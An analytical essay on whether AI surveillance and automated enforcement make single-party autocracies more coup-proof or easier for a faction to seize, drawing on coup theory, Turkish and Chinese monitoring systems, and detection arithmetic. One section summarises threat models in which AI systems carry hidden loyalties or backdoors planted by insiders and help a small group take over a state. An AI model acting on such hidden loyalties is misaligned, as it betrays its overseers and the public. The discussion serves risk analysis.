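# Does advanced AI make single-party autocracies more coup-proof or easier for a faction to capture?

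## How autocrats lose power to insiders, and the two arguments about AI

A single-party autocracy is a state in which one party monopolises power and the party's leading bodies choose the ruler or can remove one. China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba are present-day examples, and the Soviet Union was the most powerful past one. The ruler governs through a ruling elite, made up of the senior party, military, security and state officials whose cooperation the ruler needs. In China these are, roughly, the Politburo and Central Committee, the top commanders of the People's Liberation Army, and the heads of the police and the party's discipline bodies. They carry out the ruler's orders and are also the people best placed to remove the ruler. Writers on AI and on authoritarian politics disagree about what happens once rulers use software to monitor these officials and machines to carry out some of the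 orders. Some expect that nobody will be able to remove the ruler, while others expect that a small group controlling the machines could take over the whole state at once.

Rulers have good reason to fear insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body. Members of their own government, army or security forces removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

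The 68 percent figure pools party states with military juntas and monarchies, so it is not an estimate for single-party autocracies alone. It also leaves out removal by a vote of the leadership, a route that a single-party elite has and most other elites lack. In October 1964, for example, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out of office, which would count as a constitutional exit under Svolik's definition.

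Communist parties have faced few military coups. Party committees and political officers operate throughout the army, and commanders are party members who owe their promotions to the party. Conflict within the elite has more often taken the form of a purge, in which the ruler removes officials he distrusts and often has them arrested. Stalin's purge of the late 1930s killed three of the Red Army's five marshals. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, his successor Hua Guofeng used the leadership's guard unit to arrest the Gang of Four, a faction around Mao's widow.

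### The steps of a coup

A coup is an illegal attempt by members of the elite to remove the ruler, whether or not it succeeds. The plotters are a faction, meaning a group within the ruling elite that acts together to gain or keep power. To recruit, they have to sound out colleagues, any of whom may report them to the security police, and they have to keep the plot secret as more people join. On the day of the coup, they have to seize command points: the ruler's person or residence, the defence ministry, the main headquarters and the broadcasters. They also have to convince uncommitted officers that the coup will succeed.

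Plots often have enough willing people, but those people also need a way to coordinate. In *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books on social coordination, Richard Ngo recounts that by 1978 essentially all of Ghana's senior military leaders wanted to be rid of President Acheampong. They could not all meet without him because it would have looked too suspicious, so each could only guess what the others would do. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

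The Ghanaian case comes from *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. About half of the attempts failed. Earlier scholars had mostly treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* is the best-known work that treats it as a battle, although it also describes guns as "an aid to persuasion". Singh argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers therefore act on what they believe other officers are about to do.

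The officers on both sides of a coup belong to the same army. They want to run the country, not wreck it in a civil war, and none wants to end up on the losing side. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers pushed them towards whichever side looked likely to win.

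Ngo puts the same idea as a threshold model. Let *x* be the share of officers who appear to back the coup, and *f*(*x*) the share who would back it after seeing *x*. Support grows where *f*(*x*) is larger than *x* and shrinks where it is smaller. In a coup, the pressure to be on the winning side is so strong that the curve is S-shaped, with a steep middle. Only two outcomes are then stable, everyone with the ruler or everyone with the plotters, and a tipping point lies between them. If the tipping point is 30 percent, raising the plotters' apparent support from 25 to 35 percent changes the support they end up with from almost nobody to almost everybody.

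Because appearances matter so much, plotters work hard at what Singh calls "making a fact". They take the radio station and announce that they have already won, rather than explain why they deserve to. Or they gather the generals in a room, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, the generals take the silence as evidence of support. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers, helped by a government that had revealed its fear of him by broadcasting warnings. A minority can win even against a ruler whom most of the army prefers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains that a tenth of the army can storm the key buildings and keep the senior commanders quiet, while the loyal majority stands aside because its members do not know that they are the majority.

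A coup that has every material advantage can fail by the same logic. In August 1991 nearly all the senior members of the Soviet government moved against Mikhail Gorbachev. They let Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reach the Russian parliament, where he made speeches while his allies spread word that officers were deserting the plot. The plotters had overwhelming force around the building, but they quarrelled, came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the assault. In Spain ten years earlier, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that this broadcast defeated it.

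Orbach accepts the core of this account but thinks Singh applies it too widely. Seven of Singh's eight close case studies come from Ghana, and the dataset starts in 1950, after the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. In two older cases, ideology determined what officers expected of each other. Both sides in the German plot of July 1944 assumed soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so the news that he had survived was enough to defeat it. The Tokyo rebels of February 1936 had sympathizers among the senior generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The Turkish plotters of 2016 used a tactic Singh would recommend, seizing a major television station, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's iPhone.

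These objections change the theory less than they may seem to. Hitler's survival and the emperor's order mattered because each officer could infer from them what the others would do. Both cases suggest that officers in a party state could likewise base their expectations on the party's standing, so plotters would need to act in the party's name as well as control its tanks. The Turkish case is a warning against relying on one broadcaster to shape those expectations, since no single broadcaster now reaches everyone, a change Luttwak also notes. But a party that controls its country's networks could close the channel Erdoğan used, and a faction that took over those controls could close it to the ruler.

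### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Coup-proofing refers to the measures a ruler takes to make coups less likely to be tried or to succeed. Russia is an example, although it is not a single-party autocracy today. The historian Stephen Kotkin (2026), in *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, points out that under Putin, as under Stalin, the bodyguard directorate is separate from the main security police, so the agency with the most power to arrest people does not also guard the president. Rulers also give several agencies overlapping jurisdictions and let them fight, which is one form of counterbalancing.

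Any arrangement for protecting a ruler faces the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him. The plotters against Gorbachev in August 1991 included the KGB chairman and the defence minister, the two men most responsible for keeping him and the Soviet state safe. Jack Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also be disloyal by staying in barracks while a crowd or a rebel force brings the ruler down. Paine argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the old one unless the opposition is radical enough to threaten everyone in the elite.

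Rulers have the same worry about individuals, which creates a loyalty-competence trade-off. Able subordinates are more dangerous, so rulers often prefer loyal, less able ones. Kotkin's example is the former construction foreman and personal companion of Putin's who oversaw the invasion of Ukraine until May 2024. Such appointments make the ruler somewhat safer, but the state fights and governs worse.

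### The argument that AI makes rulers coup-proof

If AI could give a ruler capable servants who never plot, these old trade-offs would loosen or disappear. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier described this possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises the idea: AI offers an autocrat two ways out, monitoring subordinates more closely and replacing them.

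The argument for monitoring is that plotters leave traces in calls, journeys, meetings and money as they recruit and hide. Rulers have always been able to pay informants to look for these traces, but informants have their own interests and may belong to the plot. Software can flag a change in an official's spending or meeting schedule without relying on informants. Elite monitoring, the surveillance of officials and officers rather than the public, also needs far less reach than surveillance of a whole population because the ruling elite is small. It can work without catching many plotters, since officials who believe the system would notice an unusual gathering will not gather. The difficulty that Ghana's generals had in 1978 then becomes permanent. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, similarly predicts that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out civil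 servants who slow-walk orders, leak or refuse to cooperate.

Replacement goes further because it removes the people a plotter would need to persuade. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its anchors do not exist, and was pleased that they need no salary and will not get arrested. Gunitsky adds that they will not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The largest step would be automated force, in which weapons, police systems and command software carry out orders with few or no human operators. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow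 them, and that totally loyal drones and robots would end that dependence. On this view, the outcome of a coup would no longer depend on which side undecided officers expect to win, as it does in Singh's account.

Of these two routes, monitoring is much closer to present practice but protects the ruler less. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because somebody still has to make the arrest, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Monitoring also flags loyal people and misses real threats, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) stress in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A ruler who wants the full protection claimed for AI therefore has to automate enforcement too, and the opposing argument starts from that step.

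### The argument that AI makes the state easier to capture

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research institute Forethought, sets out the capture risk. It describes three ways a very small group could seize a state, whether an autocracy or a democracy. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. They could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the person they appear to serve. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design and hacking.

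This argument is clearest when compared with the steps of an ordinary coup. A faction that controls the software has hardly anyone to recruit, and so little to hide. The command points are reduced to a few systems and the people with access to them. The faction also has less persuading to do, since machines, unlike soldiers, don't wait to see which side their colleagues favour. It doesn't even need to control every system. Davidson argued on AXRP that if 10 percent of the systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotters would win, much as past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed put. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the case for the loyal automated army, but alongside it they list political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattack as ways to take such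 an army over.

Gunitsky and Schneier raise a related worry without assuming superhuman machines. They argue that a ruler needs engineers for these systems but cannot judge their work, and so comes to depend on a few "digital praetorians", named after the guard that installed and overthrew Roman emperors.

Two features of the Forethought analysis limit how well it applies to a party state. First, it uses "coup" more broadly than most students of autocracy do, to include an elected head of state who removes the limits on the office. An established autocrat has largely done this already, and an army loyal to him alone protects him from coups. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are the parts of the analysis that threaten him. Second, the analysis depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments and armies have deployed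 AI in key roles. It leaves open how soon a cautious party would let those conditions arise.

Both sides expect automated systems to obey whoever controls them, without the human hesitation that has stopped coups. They disagree about whether the ruler can keep that control to himself.

### Four outcomes

Much of the disagreement also comes from treating four outcomes as one: how often insiders attempt a coup, how often coups succeed, how long the ruler survives, and how much a successful faction gains. These can move in different directions.

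*When Coups Win* (Francesco Capozza, 2026), a theoretical paper, most clearly separates how often coups are attempted from how often they succeed. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk. In simplified form, if they would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, a coup with probability *p* of succeeding is worth attempting when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If plotters move as soon as their chances reach that level, the historical success rate will be close to it, however good or bad the regime's defences are. Capozza uses this to explain why the observed rate has stayed near one half while attempts have collapsed. AI surveillance could make favourable moments very rare without changing the success rate, so anyone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the surveillance did nothing.

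A ruler's risk of falling to a coup depends on how often insiders attempt one and how often they succeed. If they try in one year out of ten and half of the attempts succeed, the ruler has a 5 percent chance of being overthrown each year. If they try in one year out of fifty and half still succeed, the chance is 1 percent. Coup counts leave out other threats to the ruler's survival, such as poor health, popular revolt and votes in the party's leading bodies.

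The size of the prize affects both how much a successful coup matters and how many are attempted. Leonid Brezhnev, who took over from Khrushchev in 1964, had to govern with the colleagues who had put him there. Forethought argues that the winner of an AI-enabled coup could replace every human supporter, including the closest allies, and might stay in power indefinitely. In the formula above, plotters need a one-half chance of success if the prize equals what they would lose by failing, but only a one-quarter chance if the prize is three times as large. So AI could make coups rarer through surveillance while making each opportunity more tempting and each success more complete, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence against the others.

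The ruler's security is also different from the party's. Khrushchev lost office in 1964, but the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years. Under Stalin, the ruler was safe but the party's leading members were not. This was an extreme case of personalization, the shift of power from the party's collective bodies to the ruler himself. A system that reports every private conversation among Central Committee members to the ruler would hinder a lawful vote to dismiss him as much as an illegal plot. The reverse of Khrushchev's case occurred in August 1991. The coup against Gorbachev failed and he returned to office, but within days Yeltsin had suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

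## Detecting a plot among officials

Monitoring officials takes four steps. The state collects records about them, software converts each official's records into a score, someone decides how high a score must be to raise an alarm, and someone acts on the alarm.

Chinese police systems already collect most of the data needed for the first step. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that predictive-policing software there searches texts, calls, payments, flights, video, DNA swabs, mail deliveries and even water and power use for people who look suspicious. Officials leave these traces too, along with meeting schedules, travel claims and personnel files. Much of the gain from AI comes from combining these records, which, as *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* points out, used to sit in separate systems. For example, a general's dinner with a provincial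 police chief is unremarkable on its own, but it would look more suspicious if both men left their phones at home that evening and the general's brother had just moved his savings abroad. Three different agencies may hold the records of the dinner, the phones and the savings.

AI surveillance is powerful once the state knows whom it is looking for. Kang (2025) describes the pursuit of Li Chuanliang, a retired Chinese official who fled abroad. The authorities monitored his communications, seized his assets and followed his movements in police databases. They also identified and detained more than 40 of his friends, relatives and associates, using facial recognition to trace some of them through their cab drivers. Finding a plotter whom nobody yet suspects is harder. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats the two tasks as different in kind: AI can confirm a known suspect's identity, but it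 is far less reliable at picking out risky people when there are no prior grounds for suspicion.

### A loyalty score for officers

The best-documented attempt to score officers for loyalty comes from Turkey, which is not a single-party autocracy. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish navy set up a unit to run the FETÖ-Meter, named after the government's term for the religious movement it blames for the coup. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes the tool as an Excel-based algorithm designed by Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, which makes it much simpler than AI. The unit drew data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking records and the call and internet records of about a million mobile numbers. According to Turkey's state news agency, the unit profiled at least 810,000 people.

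Each criterion on the scorecard carried points. Marrying after little or no engagement added 0.05 to an officer's score, having planned a holiday just before the coup added 0.2, and donating to an organisation that the government later closed added 3. An officer with less than 1 point was to be monitored, 1 to 2 points meant a thorough investigation, 2 to 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more meant certain dismissal. A pro-government journalist who published the scorecard wrote that a score of zero was almost impossible, and that an officer who achieved it still faced investigation.

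Good performance also raised the score, apparently because the government believed that the movement had helped its own people win promotion. Rulers already tend to distrust able subordinates, and the formula made that distrust part of the score. If the points simply add up, an officer with high grades, early promotion, excellent evaluations, staff college, a job as a senior commander's aide and a NATO posting could reach 2.5 points, enough for suspension or dismissal without any recorded link to the movement.

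Yaycı confirmed that the scorecard was genuine. There is less evidence about how the navy used it, and most of it comes from interviews with ten dismissed officers who now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper, credited the system with identifying 4,500 suspects in the navy, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had done anything wrong. The people running the system were not neutral. Yaycı picked them himself, either from officers close to him or from officers prosecuted in earlier trials that the government now attributes to the movement.

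### How detection limits the size of a plot

Even an imperfect detector can be dangerous to plotters because they must risk detection many times. Suppose the security services detect each approach to a potential recruit with probability *d*, independently of the others. A plot that needs *n* approaches then stays hidden with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for plots of different sizes.

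| Chance of detecting each approach | 5 approaches | 10 approaches | 20 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If each approach to a potential recruit has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, plotters can make 13 approaches and still have a better than even chance of secrecy, but at 20 percent they can make only three. Approaches that end in refusal also carry this risk, so if half of the people they sound out refuse, plotters who need ten recruits have to make about twenty approaches without being exposed.

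An official who approaches a colleague about a plot already risks being reported, and monitoring software adds a second risk of detection. If colleagues report 5 percent of approaches and software independently detects 16 percent, the combined chance of detection is 1 − (0.95 × 0.84), or about 20 percent. The two probably reinforce each other, because a colleague who suspects that software has recorded the approach has a strong reason to report it first, since silence would look like consent.

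AI can affect both variables in the formula, since monitoring raises *d* and concentrating force in a few automated systems lowers *n*. A plot that needs twenty approaches has a 36 percent chance of staying secret when the risk per approach is 5 percent. If automation reduces the number of approaches needed to three, the chance rises to 51 percent, even if monitoring raises the risk per approach to 20 percent. A ruler who installs both kinds of system could therefore end up more exposed to a plot than before.

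The weakest assumption is that the risk of detection at each approach is independent of the others. Plotters usually start with the people they trust most, so early approaches are safer than later ones. More important, a group that finds one safe way to talk can keep using it. Suppose half of all plots have such a channel and run no risk, while the other half face a 40 percent risk at each approach. The average risk is still 20 percent, but about half of the plots that make twenty approaches stay hidden, whereas the simple formula predicts 1 percent. Monitoring on this scale would catch careless plotters but miss almost all the careful ones.

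### False alarms among the public and among officials

Every detector also flags innocent people, and how many depends on where its operators set the threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but leads the regime to punish more loyal people, which breeds grievances and floods the security services with useless leads. Raising it creates fewer grievances but misses more threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this tradeoff the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that better engineering cannot remove it, and that regimes tend to swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash".

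The main example given of whiplash is China's Health Code, the phone app that assigned people green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. Its errors quarantined people who had no workable way to appeal, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. After nationwide demonstrations that November, Beijing abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. The example shows that a rigid threshold can provoke a backlash. But it is weak evidence about how a ruler would run a detector aimed at a few thousand officials, because the app was built around infection risk rather than disloyalty, and economic strain also pushed Beijing to give way.

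The case against mass prediction is stronger because it rests on arithmetic. If ten people in a million are real threats, a detector that flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged will be a threat. The police can either ignore the list, which makes the system useless, or investigate everyone on it and spend almost all their effort on the wrong people.

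If the same detector is used on a ruling elite of 3,000 officials that includes 6 plotters, it flags all or nearly all 6 plotters and about 30 loyal officials. About one in six flagged officials is therefore a plotter. This share is higher than in the general population because plotters are 200 times more common among these officials than threats are among the public, not because the detector is more accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly warn that human checks create a bottleneck when a system runs across a whole country, but a security service can assign a full team to each of 36 people.

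Whether a one-in-six chance of guilt justifies removing an official depends on how much harm each kind of error does to the ruler. If missing a plotter does him harm *M* and removing a loyal official does him harm *F*, removing a person whose chance of guilt is *q* is worthwhile when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*. At one in six, this means *M* must be more than five times *F*. A frightened ruler who expects to die in a successful coup may well find that condition met and decide to remove all 36. For the public list, *M* would have to be about a thousand times *F*, which makes mass prediction impractical.

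Mistakes about officials do more harm than mistakes about ordinary citizens, though. A wrongly flagged official may run an army group or a ministry, and the state may have no equally good replacement. He also has patrons, subordinates and perhaps troops. If he learns that he is under suspicion, he has a motive to join a real plot or strike first. Missing a plotter is also more dangerous, because one commander near the capital threatens the regime more than a thousand angry citizens in the provinces.

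The example also makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice, because it assumes that a plot exists and that the state scans only once. In a year without a plot, a single scan still flags about 30 officials, all of them loyal, and the list looks much the same as it would in a year with a plot. If the state scores its officials every month and the errors are independent, the detector will flag about 340 loyal officials at least once in a year.

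Screening for spies raises the same problem in a similar population. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the use of lie detectors on government employees. Its chair's statement, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would fail about 1,600 people. A test set to fail only about 40 people would catch 2. At the same error rates, a ruler with 3,000 officials, 6 of them plotters, could catch about 5 plotters and accuse some 480 loyal officials, or accuse about a dozen and catch only one plotter. According to the committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an agency might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal and valuable people to improve its odds of catching one threat. The same tradeoff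 applies to a party elite.

No government has published the error rates of a system for detecting coups, so it is unknown how close AI comes to 99 percent on this task. The nearest measurements come from companies trying to catch employees who steal data. *Insight-LLM* (2025), a detector that combines several kinds of evidence with a language model, found more than 94 percent of malicious behaviour with a false-alarm rate below 5 percent on CERT, a standard set of simulated company records. If those figures carried over to the 3,000 officials, the list would contain 5 or 6 plotters and up to 150 loyal people. At that upper limit, about one in 28 people on the list would be a plotter.

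Combining sources greatly improves detection. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) also used the CERT records, and cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 by requiring evidence from behaviour, email and the sequence of events. Email alone gave much weaker coverage of the guilty employees. One comparison method raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost none of the insiders.

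Results on CERT probably overstate what these detectors can do. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a newer and more varied simulation on which existing methods scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.99 on CERT. The score combines the share of insiders found with the share of alarms that are correct. Flynt also built a harder test, covering 51 days at an imaginary company, in which only 106 of the 2,904 records came from the three employees who posed a threat. One was careless, one was disgruntled and let it show, and the third was malicious and wrote deliberately neutral messages. Flynt ran ten language models on the records. Models that were equally good at reaching the right final verdict differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised on ordinary activity. In one scenario, an attacker telephoned a colleague and then logged in through the colleague's account. The weaker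 models noticed the attack but misjudged the victim's part in it.

A coup plot would probably be harder to detect than any of this. An employee who steals files leaves a record by copying them, whereas a plotter mostly has to talk. A detector also needs past cases to learn from, and party states have had few coups. Corruption is much more common and leaves a money trail, which may be why China has tried using its best-known system for monitoring officials to find corruption.

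### China's Zero Trust system

The original account of that system is Chen's February 2019 article in the *South China Morning Post*, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies developed Zero Trust. It could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases and map each official's social relationships. It looked for events such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. It calculated the probability that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village road that the government had paid for had been built.

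Discipline officials spent many hours labelling unusual patterns by hand to train the software, and they checked its results before acting. A researcher on the project said the software was usually right but poor at explaining its conclusions. When it flagged an official, a superior might simply call him in and warn him. Between 2012 and 2019, the system helped catch 8,721 officials for embezzlement, abuse of power, misuse of funds or nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

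These numbers do not show how accurate Zero Trust was. The authorities found that the 8,721 people had done wrong, but Chen does not say how many loyal or honest officials the system flagged by mistake, or how many corrupt ones it missed.

The political resistance to the experiment is more informative. Its designers confined it to 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, mostly poor places far from the centres of power. One researcher said the aim was to avoid provoking large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. Even in these places, officials did not want to hand over their data, although they usually gave way "with a bit of pressure". Some questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. By early 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had shut the system down, and a discipline official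 in one of the few places still using it said his agency was under enormous pressure.

Officials may have dropped Zero Trust because it worked too well, an explanation that the article's full headline raises and Gunitsky repeats. This is plausible but remains an inference, since none of the local governments answered Chen's questions, and a researcher said only that they might "not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Officials with modest power were clearly able to get rid of a system that was watching them. Members of the Politburo or senior generals would have far more power to resist, but monitoring them would also matter far more to the ruler, who might be ready to impose it anyway.

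The party has not given up the idea. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that the party's central discipline commission called in January 2026 for a digital system of inspection and supervision. It also quotes a Chinese scholar who urged platforms that would analyse capital flows, shareholdings and kinship ties across departments. In a March 2025 account published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Stefanie Kam describes discipline investigators using the language model DeepSeek. In one case, Kam writes, the model traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, work that would have taken three months by hand.

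These uses still concern money, so they don't show that the software can recognise a plot. They matter for coups mainly because a ruler with evidence of corruption against most of his officials can remove any of them whenever he likes, whether or not a plot exists.

### Evasion, feigned loyalty and deterrence

People stop sending signals that they know a system is watching for. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives the examples of using coded language, leaving phones at home, and returning to paper and conversation. It points out that a model trained on last month's behaviour then looks for the wrong things. This argument applies equally to a small group. Senior officials are better at evasion than ordinary citizens because some of them bought the system, some receive its reports, and all of them have legitimate reasons to meet in private.

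Officials who plot have one disadvantage, which is that their normal lives are so well documented that a gap stands out. One of Flynt's scenarios depends on such a gap, a login with no activity after it, which software can find only by searching for expected events that did not happen. If a general turns off his phone every Thursday, the system can detect the gaps. He can reduce the risk by leaving gaps all the time, or by persuading many innocent colleagues to leave them too.

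Plotters can also hide by making innocent people look guilty. Turkish prosecutors treated use of the messaging app ByLock as evidence of membership in the Gülen movement, and on the FETÖ-Meter it was worth 4 points, more than enough on its own for dismissal. In December 2017 the Ankara prosecutor's office found that another program had redirected 11,480 mobile phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge, according to DW's *Turkey to review over 10,000 arrested coup suspects* (2017). The chief prosecutor said that the movement had set up the redirection to make its real members harder to trace. If so, the tactic worked for a while and harmed thousands of people who had nothing to do with the movement.

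Officials who know that software is grading them will also feign loyalty by praising the ruler, attending the right meetings and avoiding the wrong friends. Anastasopoulos and Lian, drawing on the economist Timur Kuran, argue that such displays mislead rulers about how much discontent there is. Nearly everyone in an elite has always professed loyalty, so the ruler learns almost nothing from more of it. He can treat outward loyalty as suspicious, roughly as the Turkish scorecard treated good performance, but then it is hard to distinguish his most devoted officials from his most careful enemies.

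Yet a system can prevent plots even if it can't detect them. An official decides whether to sound out a colleague based on how risky he thinks it is. If officials think each approach carries a 20 percent risk of exposure when the real risk is 5 percent, a plot that requires twenty approaches looks almost hopeless to them, although it would have a 36 percent chance of staying secret. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this effect the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Fienberg found something similar with the polygraph, which may deter violations and draw out confessions as long as the people tested believe it works.

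The bluff works only as long as people believe the system does. Fienberg concluded that in the long run a test's usefulness depends on its validity, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to turn to anger once citizens see the system fail. Officials are likely to see through it sooner than citizens, because they hear which colleagues it has wrongly accused, and those who handle its reports know how many are worthless. But a plotter stands to lose far more than a citizen who posts a joke, so even a slight suspicion that the system works may keep him quiet. Belief in the system can also mislead the ruler. Fienberg's committee worried that overconfidence in the polygraph would lead agencies to neglect other precautions, and a ruler who trusts his software might reasonably cut back on informants and rival guards.

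### The Wagner mutiny

A warning protects a ruler only if he believes it and acts on it. Russia in June 2023 is an example, though it is not a single-party state. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, seized the army's command centre in the southern city of Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, demanding the removal of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The column came within 120 miles of the capital before he agreed to a deal and turned it back.

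According to intelligence assessments shared with The Washington Post, Russian security services warned Putin at least two or three days before Prigozhin's rebellion that he might be preparing one. The Kremlin strengthened the presidential guard and handed out more weapons, but did little else. Some in the security establishment thought the preparations were a bluff. The defence ministry had just ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of the company, so he had good reason to put pressure on the Kremlin without intending to fight. It would have been just as hard to tell with a scoring system whether he was bluffing, because the preparations for a mutiny and for a bluff are nearly identical.

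Once the mutiny began, local commanders received no clear orders for most of the day and chose not to fight. Many could not believe that Wagner was moving without some agreement from the Kremlin. A senior NATO official told the Post that some important figures in Moscow seemed to be waiting to see whether Prigozhin would succeed, as one would expect from Singh's account of coups. Putin was also reluctant to arrest Prigozhin, whose company served Russian interests in Syria, Libya and elsewhere.

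The Post relied on anonymous Ukrainian and other European officials. Officials in Western governments corroborated the account, but the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed it as nonsense. Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023), published two days after the march, gives a different account, in which American officials knew about the preparations, Putin did not, and parts of Russian intelligence colluded with Prigozhin. If the Post is right, Putin already had two or three days' notice, and better AI detection would have added little. On Chatham House's account, better detection could have helped him, but only if the warning reached him without passing through the services that were keeping quiet.

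## Purges, and coups launched to escape them

A ruler who takes a warning seriously will usually want to remove the people named in it. Officials who expect a purge may try to remove him first, in a preemptive coup. AI monitoring could make such coups either rarer or more common.

Consider an official whose position is worth *U* to him. If he waits, the ruler purges him with probability *p*. If he strikes, he succeeds with probability *s* and wins a prize worth *V*. Suppose that a purge and a failed coup both leave him with nothing. Striking then pays when

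*sV* > (1 − *p*)*U*.

If *U* = 1, *V* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.3, striking is worth 0.45 on average. It is therefore the official's better option once his chance of keeping his position falls below 45 percent (*p* above 55 percent), even though the coup would probably fail. An official who felt completely safe would need a success chance of at least 67 percent to strike, while one who thought his removal 90 percent likely would need only about 7 percent.

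The ruler can change this calculation by treating purged officials less harshly. If a purged official keeps a pension and his freedom, worth 0.3 to him, a coup is worth attempting only when *p* exceeds 79 percent. If he moves to a lesser post worth 0.5, a coup is never worth attempting, because even certain removal leaves him better off than a coup with these odds. Executing failed plotters also discourages coups, but only if mere suspects fare better, since suspects who expect to be executed anyway have no reason to hold back.

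Monitoring affects both the chance that a coup succeeds (*s*) and an official's risk of being purged (*p*). If it halves *s* to 0.15, an official in the example strikes only when *p* exceeds about 78 percent, so monitoring deters officials who have no particular reason to think they are under suspicion. But it also gives some officials such a reason. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged 36 of 3,000 officials, 30 of them loyal. If the ruler means to remove all 36 and nobody knows who they are, each official faces a 1.2 percent risk and does not strike. If the list leaks, all 36, including the 30 who were loyal, have the same motive to strike, because they expect to be removed anyway.

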